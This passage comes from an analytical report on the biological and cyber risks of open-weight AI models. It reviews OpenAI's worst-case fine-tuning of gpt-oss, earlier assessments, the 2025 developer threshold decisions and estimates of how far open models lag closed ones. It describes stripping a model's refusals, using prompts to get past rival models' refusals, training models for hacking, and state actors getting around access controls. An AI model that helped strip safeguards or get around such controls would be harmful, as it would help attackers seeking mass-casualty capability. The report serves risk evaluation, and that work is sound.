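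On ProtocolQA, the fully trained version scored below the median expert's 42% and far below the 54% baseline. All the extra work raised its score by less than 2 points. The margin of error is about 8 points on ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions, and about 12 points on TroubleshootingBench, which has 52, so the small gains on both tests could be due to chance.

Wallace and colleagues also had the model answer each multiple-choice question many times and took the most common answer, but this did not help. Polling corrects scattered mistakes but reinforces consistent ones. If a model chooses the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, a large enough poll will almost always return the wrong one.

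Nobody tried restoring the biology data that OpenAI had cut from the model's original training, as an attacker might, and this omission could have mattered more. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained on the full biology data, and found that the two did about equally well on biology tests. They took this as a sign that restoring the data would bring no quick gain. This evidence is only indirect, and they list such training among the methods that might have raised the scores further.

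SecureBio ran four more tests, on human pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the worst-case versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. OpenAI noted that the browsing software used with R1-0528 made the comparison with that model somewhat uncertain. SecureBio also gave the models longer design tasks and questioned them by hand, and it judged o3 more reliable and thorough in that work.

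### Results in hacking

The additional training helped even less with hacking. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the specially trained version scored 3 percentage points below o3, counting a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. Its lead over the ordinary gpt-oss was small enough to be due to chance.

Wallace and colleagues also used five simulated computer networks, in which a model had to link several steps into a complete attack. Four were easy and one was medium, and they expected that a security professional could solve them all. Every model scored 0% without hints. The paper implies that some models succeeded with hints, but the model card reports that none did.

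Removing refusals could not help, because the released model had never refused these tasks. Web browsing also helped little. The model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something that helped it progress in only 4%. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

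Wallace and colleagues tried several additions, including training on a stronger model's successful solutions and scaffolding that generated several possible next steps and chose the best. None added more than 4 percentage points. But their scaffolding was fairly simple, and they acknowledge that software dividing an attack among several copies of a model might do better.

An attacker can also simply keep trying. To estimate how far that would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a formula to the model's results:

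chance of at least one success in *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one try, and α allows for tries that fail for the same reason, with α = 1 meaning that every try is independent. For example, if *p* is 10%, a 75% chance of success takes about 14 tries when α is 1 and about 170 when α is 0.5. For gpt-oss on the professional challenges, they estimated that a 75% chance of success would take 367 tries. Someone searching a downloaded program for flaws can keep going after that many failures, but someone attacking a live system would probably set off alarms long before making that many tries.

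These limits apply to the methods of mid-2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Both are closed models, so the rise does not show how far anyone could have improved gpt-oss. But gpt-oss failed mostly because of general weaknesses in how it carried out tasks, and if better training can correct those, a later attacker could use that training on the same weights.

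### How far the comparison can be trusted

OpenAI compared its fully trained model with ordinary versions of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, using prompts to get past their refusals where necessary. It did not fine-tune these rivals, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the rivals' worst-case capabilities.

Fine-tuning the rival models too would probably have raised their scores and made gpt-oss look like an even smaller addition to what people could already download, so leaving this out erred on the side of caution for OpenAI's decision. But it also means the study probably understates how dangerous the existing open models were, since it gives a worst case for gpt-oss and only a minimum for the others.

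The other comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High threshold. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, described o3 as close to that threshold. o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. A model could therefore score below o3 and still be close to the threshold. OpenAI had also just treated ChatGPT Agent, a newer system, as High in biology.

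One outside reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something its other tests missed. That seems right, given how often novices in the later laboratory trial went wrong after getting plausible advice. But it also means that the reassuring verdict relies heavily on troubleshooting, and so depends largely on whether an attacker needs help with faulty procedures.

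Nobody outside OpenAI can check the verdict. METR asked for clear criteria for a High rating, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, and the review improved the study. For example, after METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, OpenAI replaced a version of the test that had overestimated the models.

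METR was not asked about attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. As an example of a case outside the study's scope, it described a biology start-up that might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and then publish the new weights, which other people could develop further.

### What the earlier assessments tried

Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier open releases, including Llama 3, for estimating harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Their criticism of refusal tests is fair, but several assessments before 2025 did more than measure refusals. The table shows the methods each assessment used to bring out a model's best performance. "None reported" means the published account mentions none.

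| Assessment | Refusals removed? | Web or paper search | Scaffolding | Training on the subject | Large-scale reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza exercise (Llama 2) | Yes | By users | None reported | One $20 attempt | None reported |
| RAND planning trial (two chatbots) | No | By users | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI planning trial (GPT-4) | For experts only | By users | None reported | None reported | None reported |
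| Meta planning trial (Llama 3 and 3.1) | Not stated | By users and model | Search, documents and code | None reported | None reported |
| WMDP exam (Mixtral, Yi-34B and others) | Not needed | None | None | None reported | None reported |
| Meta hacking trial with 62 employees (Llama 3.1) | Yes | By users | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Meta autonomous attacks (Llama 3 and others) | Unclear | None reported | Simple | None | None reported |
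| Known vulnerabilities (Llama 2, Mixtral and others) | No | By model | Simple | None reported | None reported |
| Cybench (Llama 3.1 and others) | No | None reported | Simple | None reported | None reported |
| Wallace and colleagues (gpt-oss, 2025) | Yes | By model | Several kinds | Yes | Yes, added to OpenAI's own |

Before 2025, the hackathon team were the only testers who trained a model on the dangerous subject to make it more capable. Their attempt cost $20 and brought no noticeable improvement. No assessment used large-scale reinforcement learning, which is partly understandable because DeepSeek did not publish its method for training reasoning models until January 2025.

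### Removing refusals and adding ability

"Fine-tuning" often refers to two kinds of further training with very different effects. Removing refusals gives a user access to what the model can already do, which can raise a score from zero to a high one, as it did for gpt-oss on the long-form questions. Training for ability tries to make the model do something it could not do before, and it takes specialist data and much more computing power.

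In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the refusals from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP and their willingness to help with a set of dangerous requests. Removing the safeguards substantially increased effective dangerous capability, with larger increases in larger models.

Larger models can show a larger increase without having learned anything. Suppose a small model knows 40% of some hazardous material and a large one knows 80%. Both answer 10% of dangerous requests at first, and 95% once someone has removed their refusals. If we multiply knowledge by willingness to answer, the small model's score rises from 4% to 38% and the large model's from 8% to 76%. The large model's increase is twice as big only because it already knew twice as much.

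Careless retraining can make a model worse. In one of the toolkit's runs, the smallest Qwen2.5 model's score fell from 51% to 45% on WMDP biology and also dropped on ordinary factual questions. The gpt-oss scores fell slightly on two of the four biology tests after refusals were removed, though that could be due to chance.

Leaving refusals in place affects the assessments in the table most where the tasks were openly dangerous. It could have hidden a lot of capability in RAND's trial, and in Meta's if its models refused too. It matters less for ordinary laboratory questions, which models rarely refuse, and not at all for WMDP.

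### Search tools and scaffolding

Giving gpt-oss web access raised its tacit knowledge score by about 8 points, the largest gain from any step on a test that the released model did not refuse. Tests run without search tools can therefore understate what a model would tell an attacker. This is less of a problem for the trials with human participants, who could search for themselves, and probably not a problem for Meta's planning trial, where the models could search too.

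The possible effect of scaffolding is harder to judge. Before gpt-oss, much of the worry about hidden ability came from work such as *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The paper surveyed ways to improve a finished model, including tools, better prompts, scaffolding and choosing among several answers. It compared them by estimating how much more computation the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most methods matched the effect of more than 5 times as much training computation, and some matched more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

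Meta used almost 50 times as much computation for Llama 3.1 405B as for the largest Llama 2. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 5 is about two-fifths of that increase, and a factor of 20 is about three-quarters. If computation alone explained the difference between the two models, one good method could have closed much of it.

That is too simple for predicting dangerous ability. Davidson and colleagues, who ran no experiments of their own, found that different methods help with different tasks. A method that gives a fivefold gain on arithmetic problems may not help at all with repairing a failed experiment, and combining two such methods won't necessarily give a 25-fold gain.

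Later hacking tests gave mixed results. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reported 95% success on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level challenges, using simple prompts and a simple agent. Earlier studies had reported 29% and 40%. Newer models may explain some of the rise, but the result still shows that researchers had underestimated what the leading models of 2024 could do on easy challenges. Google's Naptime, which raised scores by up to 20 times on short test programs, also suggests that earlier tests underestimated models. But a score can rise 20-fold only if it starts at 5% or less, so the largest gains came on tests where models had rarely succeeded before.

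In a direct retest on the harder Cybench puzzles, Llama 3.1 405B, a pre-2025 open model, solved only one more with the better agent described in *EnIGMA*. This result and gpt-oss's gains of at most 4 points suggest that scaffolding helps most when a model can already nearly do a task but the test's format gets in its way. Better scaffolding might have improved the results of Meta's autonomous attacks, but it alone would probably not have made Llama 3.1 a competent independent hacker.

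### Reasoning training

No assessment before 2025 included further reinforcement learning, which might have changed the results more than any other kind of training. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning before the study began, and Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted improvements from more of it. The ordinary chat versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek V3 had received much less reasoning training, so they had more room to improve.

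In Shanghai AI Lab's tests on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, QwQ-32B scored 21 points higher than the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of its size, and the updated R1 scored 29 points higher than the updated V3. All of OpenAI's additional training raised gpt-oss's score on the open-ended version by less than 2 points. The formats differ, but the contrast is so large that gpt-oss's small gains are a poor guide to what further training could have done for the models of 2024.

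OpenAI's assumed attacker could easily have paid the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1's training. Someone who knew DeepSeek's method and tested V3 in December 2024 by the standard OpenAI later applied to gpt-oss would have produced a model something like R1.

R1 is therefore a better starting point than V3 for estimating the worst case. On SecureBio's tests, R1-0528 with browsing scored 3 to 5 points below the fully trained gpt-oss, which was roughly level with o3. In the stage-by-stage scores for gpt-oss, the biology training added 0 to 5 points. If the same training had added about as much to R1-0528, that model would have come close to o3 on these tests. It would probably still have been worse than human experts at debugging procedures, because gpt-oss was still well short of them after the training.

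This rough estimate probably overstates what anyone could have made from V3 at the end of 2024, since R1-0528 came out five months later with additional training from DeepSeek. But an attacker might have found better biology data than OpenAI did. Because of what they left out, the earlier tests most likely missed considerable ability in the best open model of 2024, enough to bring it near o3's level in biology but not clearly past OpenAI's threshold. They seem to have missed less hacking ability in practical terms, since R1 solved few of the Cybench puzzles in CAISI's tests and even o3 could not complete OpenAI's simulated attacks without help.

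## The 2025 systems that developers placed near or over a threshold

Between May and August 2025, three developers released systems that they could not confidently place below their own capability thresholds. Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in July, and Google DeepMind issued a similar notice for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. Each company described its safeguards as a precaution, and none said it had shown that its system crossed the threshold.

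| System | Whom the threshold concerns | Baseline for measuring help | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Tools of 2023 | Could not rule the risk out |
| ChatGPT Agent | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools of 2021 | No definitive evidence, but treated as High |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Attackers with few resources | No generative AI | Alert level reached, more study needed |

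All three baselines leave out the open models of 2024, so the ratings do not measure marginal risk.

### OpenAI's early warnings

OpenAI gave its first warning on 25 February 2025, when it published safety results for deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web at length and writes reports. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) states that several biology tests placed OpenAI's models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that the company expected models to cross that line in the near future. OpenAI based this assessment on six written tests, including WMDP and BioLP-bench, and listed no trial with human novices.

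OpenAI rated deep research Medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI's policy at the time barred it from deploying a model that still rated High after safeguards, so whether a model was "on the cusp" of High or had reached it could determine whether the company could release it.

In April, OpenAI judged that o3 and o4-mini did not reach its High threshold in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Two months later, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to be rated High. It also acknowledged that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon and cannot definitively predict misuse.

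### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Every Claude model before Opus 4 ran under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds stronger protection against theft of the weights and separate models that screen questions and answers for a narrow class of weapons information.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) requires ASL-3 for a model that can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company's system card for Claude 4 words the threshold slightly differently, covering models that can help people make or obtain such weapons *and* deploy them. A model that helped with production but not deployment would meet only the first wording.

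In that card, Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out tests, which have a fairly low bar, and rule-in tests, which have a much higher one. A model that fails a rule-out test probably lacks the dangerous ability, and a model that passes a rule-in test probably has it. Many results fall between the two bars and are inconclusive. Anthropic mostly ran rule-out tests on Opus 4, and its policy requires ASL-3 for any model it has not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

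Anthropic's statement that it could no longer rule out the risk was therefore much weaker than a claim to have found it. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections and might remove them after more testing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

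### Anthropic's planning trial

The most informative evidence is a controlled trial in which people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group of 8 to 10 participants had only the internet. The other groups, which were the same size, also had a Claude model with extended reasoning, research tools and no safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed scoring guide.

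The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model released alongside Opus 4) averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. The gap of 38 percentage points between the Opus 4 and internet-only groups is far larger than any published gap in the 2024 planning trials. Every participant still made at least one critical error.

Anthropic expressed the results as multiples of the internet-only score. The table compares them with results from two other kinds of test. In the virology tasks, a model had to design and plan laboratory work by itself, and the scores reflect five attempts. In the knowledge test, graders compared the model's answers about biological weapons with experts' answers.

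| Test | Anthropic's cut-offs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | – | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | – | 63.5% | 72% |
| Knowledge questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

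Opus 4's result of 2.53× was inside the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company considered it too close to 2.8× to rule out the need for ASL-3. The size of the trial supports that judgement. Anthropic gave both the internet-only and the Opus 4 averages as plus or minus 13 points, but did not explain what the 13 stands for. If it is the standard deviation among nine people in each group, the 95% confidence interval is about 25 to 51 points for the gap between the averages and about 1.7 to 3.8 for the multiple. If it is the standard error, the interval for the gap is roughly −1 to 77 points. Either way, the true multiple could easily be above 2.8.

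The upper cut-off is harder to defend. Epoch AI pointed out that five times an internet-only score of 25% is 125%. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a rise of 80 points, would have required a score of 105%. If the scale stops at 100%, no model could have met either criterion with this comparison group. Anthropic did not publish the range of the scale or explain how it chose the cut-offs.

The other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in line on one virology task but slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the knowledge questions, which Anthropic considered unreliable because humans graded them. It matched or beat human experts on three of four sections of LAB-Bench and fell well short on the fourth, which tests how well a model reads scientific figures. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the model over three days and found substantially more risk in certain parts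 of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no evidence of uplift, but a trial of eight people could have detected only an enormous effect. Claude also had little room to improve on the internet-only group's results.

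Anthropic has continued to run written trials on newer models. *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of its report on the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, says that average scores in a virology trial ranged from 27% for the comparison group to 68% for people using Mythos Preview. People using Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

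### ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent combined the deep research tool's web research with the ability to operate a browser and run code. Fortune (2025) reported that it was OpenAI's first product rated High for biology, and that it could therefore meaningfully assist novices. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

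OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already on the cusp of High and that ChatGPT Agent added one more small improvement. This cumulative reasoning is a sensible way to avoid missing a gradual change, but outsiders can't point to a particular result that explains why o3 was below the threshold in April and ChatGPT Agent was not in July.

The test scores alone would not explain why OpenAI placed ChatGPT Agent near or over a threshold. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, it did no better than earlier OpenAI models. It had the highest score on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, but every model scored below the median expert's 42%. On the tacit knowledge exam, every model scored above the 80th-percentile expert's 63%, but none exceeded the experts' consensus score of 80%.

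SecureBio found a clearer improvement in literature-search tasks. On ten very difficult questions that required information from particular publications, ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap exaggerates the general difference between the two models. However, its specialists also found the agent better at citing obscure papers and handling several connected requests at once, abilities they thought would be particularly useful to someone with bad intentions.

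OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They thought an undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. This evidence is weakest for novices, the group OpenAI's threshold covers.

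The next month, OpenAI also decided to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind defines a "critical capability level" as one at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without suitable safeguards. It also sets a lower alert threshold to give early warning that a model is approaching that level.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) places the model at the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. A model reaches the critical level if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind said it needed further study to decide whether the model had also reached the critical level, and added safeguards in the meantime.

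The decision rested mainly on expert opinion. Eight internal and seven external specialists worked through attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much it would improve an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They judged that it helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process. On a separate set of written questions, the model often gave more detailed answers than earlier Gemini models, but its answers did not consistently get a user past every major obstacle. Outside testers also found occasional mistakes that only an expert would notice.

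These estimates are less reliable than a trial with a comparison group. Virologists who forecast the results of the later laboratory trial greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, and Google DeepMind's specialists could have made a similar error.

### How the open models of 2024 compare

Each of the three companies compared its system mainly with its own earlier models, so Anthropic's planning trial has no scores for Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5. Shanghai AI Lab's laboratory tests, described earlier, allow a direct comparison, and the table shows some of those scores beside the developers' own judgements.

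| Model | ProtocolQA | BioLP-bench | Developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (open, July 2024) | 45.4% | 12.0% | Low added risk |
| Qwen2.5-72B (open, September 2024) | 39.8% | 18.2% | None published |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed, February 2025) | 73.2% | 30.3% | Below ASL-3 |
| o4-mini (closed, April 2025) | 64.8% | 45.1% | Below High |

Even the two closed models were below the threshold, according to their developers. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as "sufficiently far below" ASL-3. If Anthropic was right, the released versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 were almost certainly below ASL-3 too, since they scored much lower.

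DeepSeek V3 is harder to judge because further training might have brought it close to o3, and OpenAI's July statement implies that o3 was already near the High threshold.

On their own, some of the tests that the companies relied on gave as much reason to worry about the best models of 2024 as about those of 2025. GPT-4o, from May 2024, beat the average human score of 40% on OpenAI's virology questions, as did all the later models. On Anthropic's knowledge questions, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 18 out of 33, one more than Opus 4.

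### The later cyber thresholds

Developers were slower to place models over a threshold for hacking. ChatGPT Agent performed about as well as o3 and stayed below OpenAI's High threshold. No OpenAI model completed the company's simulated attack on an online shop, with or without hints.

Google DeepMind's critical level for assistance with cyberattacks requires a model to cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the alert threshold below that level. Deep Think also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. It solved 73 of 76 easy hacking challenges and all 13 medium ones, but only 3 of 13 hard ones. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes a passage in which Google still described Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 2026, as above the alert threshold and below the critical level.

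OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. As with ChatGPT Agent, it called this a precaution and said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Citing a leap in hacking ability, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the existing trend. It was less clear that Mythos Preview was much better in practice at finding flaws.

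The open models of 2024 were far below this level. Llama 3.1 405B had solved 3 of the 40 Cybench puzzles, while Claude Opus 4 solved about 19 in NIST's later tests. Differences in test conditions probably can't explain so large a gap. Anthropic released Opus 4 to the general public, and it applied ASL-3 because of concerns about CBRN weapons rather than hacking.

### Companies as their own judges

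The companies that sell these models also define the thresholds, choose the tests and interpret the results. They can also change the definitions, as Google DeepMind (2025) did when it revised its critical levels in September 2025 and added a new kind of level in April 2026. Such changes may well be improvements, but they make ratings from different years hard to compare.

Epoch AI reviewed eight companies' biology tests in June 2025 and concluded that outsiders mostly have to take the results on trust. Companies have a good reason to withhold some details, since a full scoring guide for a weapons plan could help an attacker, but Epoch AI found that they also left out harmless facts, such as the possible range of scores. It found no published biology assessments from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

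Developers have also sometimes published safety documentation late. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and that OpenAI had published the safety results for deep research weeks after launching it. Human trials were also rare. The Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with one.

These problems could bias the ratings in either direction. Epoch AI argued that companies have a reason to test too little or understate the danger, because a high rating brings extra work and restrictions. If so, a company that says it cannot rule out a risk is more believable than one that declares its model safe. But a company can also benefit from warning about its model, because the warning makes the model seem unusually powerful and the company unusually responsible, and supports the case for restricting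 competitors who release their weights.

The decisions had drawbacks for the companies, which is some evidence that publicity was not the main motive. Anthropic's screening models need extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic also applied ASL-3 only to Opus 4 and left Sonnet 4 under the weaker standard, although a company that mainly wanted attention could have announced the stricter rules for both. Outside specialists, including SecureBio and Deloitte, ran parts of the testing, but the companies made the final decisions.

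Others defended the precautionary approach. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for assigning a High rating without waiting for definitive evidence. Epoch AI thought that existing tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that they made the danger plausible enough to justify most of what Anthropic had done. Precaution makes sense when a missed danger could be catastrophic and a false alarm only uses some computing power and annoys a few customers. But this reasoning justifies a high rating even when the evidence is weak, so a precautionary rating is poor evidence that a model is dangerous.

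Later evidence gives the warnings limited support. In Active Site's laboratory trial, Claude Opus 4 and the other models gave novices at most a modest advantage, apparently much smaller than the large gain in Anthropic's planning trial.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Two involved research on making dangerous viruses more dangerous. Anthropic linked the cases to significant research efforts associated with "state actors of concern" who routinely got around its access controls. It did not take the cases as a sign of imminent attacks. The thresholds of 2025 were mainly about novices, but these users were apparently trained researchers, the group that OpenAI's experts had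 expected ChatGPT Agent to help most.

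## How soon open models matched those systems

Anthropic could put filters around Claude Opus 4 because it kept the weights. Nobody can do that for a downloadable model of equal ability, so it matters how soon one appears. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Most recent estimates fall between 3 and 10 months. The lag also provides an indirect check on the open models of 2024, because if they had reached a dangerous level, closed models had probably reached it some months earlier.

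### How to measure a lag

The simplest way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to compare their scores on one test. If a closed model first scores 60% in January and an open model first does so in July, the lag on that test is six months. A single test may suit one company's models, so researchers usually combine results from many.

Epoch AI combines benchmark scores in its Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better than it. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

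This method favors open models. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model with few or erratic results has a wider range of possible scores, so it can reach 5% more easily. When Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

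CAISI uses item response theory, the method that Ellison and colleagues applied to biology benchmarks. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

chance of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports ability on a points scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In May 2026 it scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and CAISI took that interval as the lag.

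### Why the estimates differ

| Published | Source | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months (6 with stricter matching) |
| July 2026 | CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
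| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The first figure comes from Epoch AI's earlier study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched it with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) for general ability and with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) for hacking. The newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

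The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as closed models released two months earlier, while CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some of them were not public. V4 Pro scored 90% on the public GPQA science questions, one point below Claude Opus 4.6, but on a private software test it scored 44% to Opus's 60%.

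*How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. The longer lag is therefore probably the better estimate for unfamiliar tasks, which include much of what an attacker would want done.

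The lag also depends on the type of task. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking exercises but nearly seven on a simulated 32-step attack. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap in hacking had narrowed. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability had grown by a month.

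### Working the dates both ways

A lag of 3 to 12 months covers all these estimates, with some room at the top. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Opus 4 in May 2025. If Opus 4 had in fact reached the dangerous level, open models should have got there between August 2025 and May 2026:

May 2025 + 3 months = August 2025
May 2025 + 12 months = May 2026

The same sum can run backwards from the last day of 2024:

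December 2024 − 3 months = about October 2024
December 2024 − 12 months = about January 2024

For an open model to have reached the dangerous level before 2025, closed models would have had to reach it by about October 2024 if the lag between them was short, or by about January 2024 if it was long. No developer reported a closed model at that level by either date. In February 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI still placed their newest models below their thresholds.

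Epoch AI's index makes it possible to check these dates against particular models.

| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | July 2024 | 129.1 |
| OpenAI o1-preview (closed) | September 2024 | 136.0 |
| OpenAI o1 (closed) | December 2024 | 142.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 (open) | December 2024 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 (open) | January 2025 | 139.9 |
| OpenAI o3 (closed) | April 2025 | 147.3 |
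| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | May 2025 | 143.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, updated (open) | May 2025 | 142.2 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version (open) | July 2025 | 145.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | April 2026 | 151.6 |

DeepSeek V3 scored about 10 points below Opus 4, a larger gap than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The uncertainty ranges for V3 (130 to 138) and Opus 4 (140 to 150) do not overlap. Llama 3.1 405B was further behind. The strongest open models of 2024 were therefore clearly weaker in general ability than Opus 4, the first system that Anthropic put under stronger safeguards.

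Alibaba's Qwen3 outscored Opus 4 nine weeks after Opus 4 came out, slightly earlier than the forward calculation predicts. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, passed o3 in January 2026, nine months after o3's release. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from April 2026, was level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had treated as High in biology. That result also fits the predicted period.

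### How much the assumptions matter

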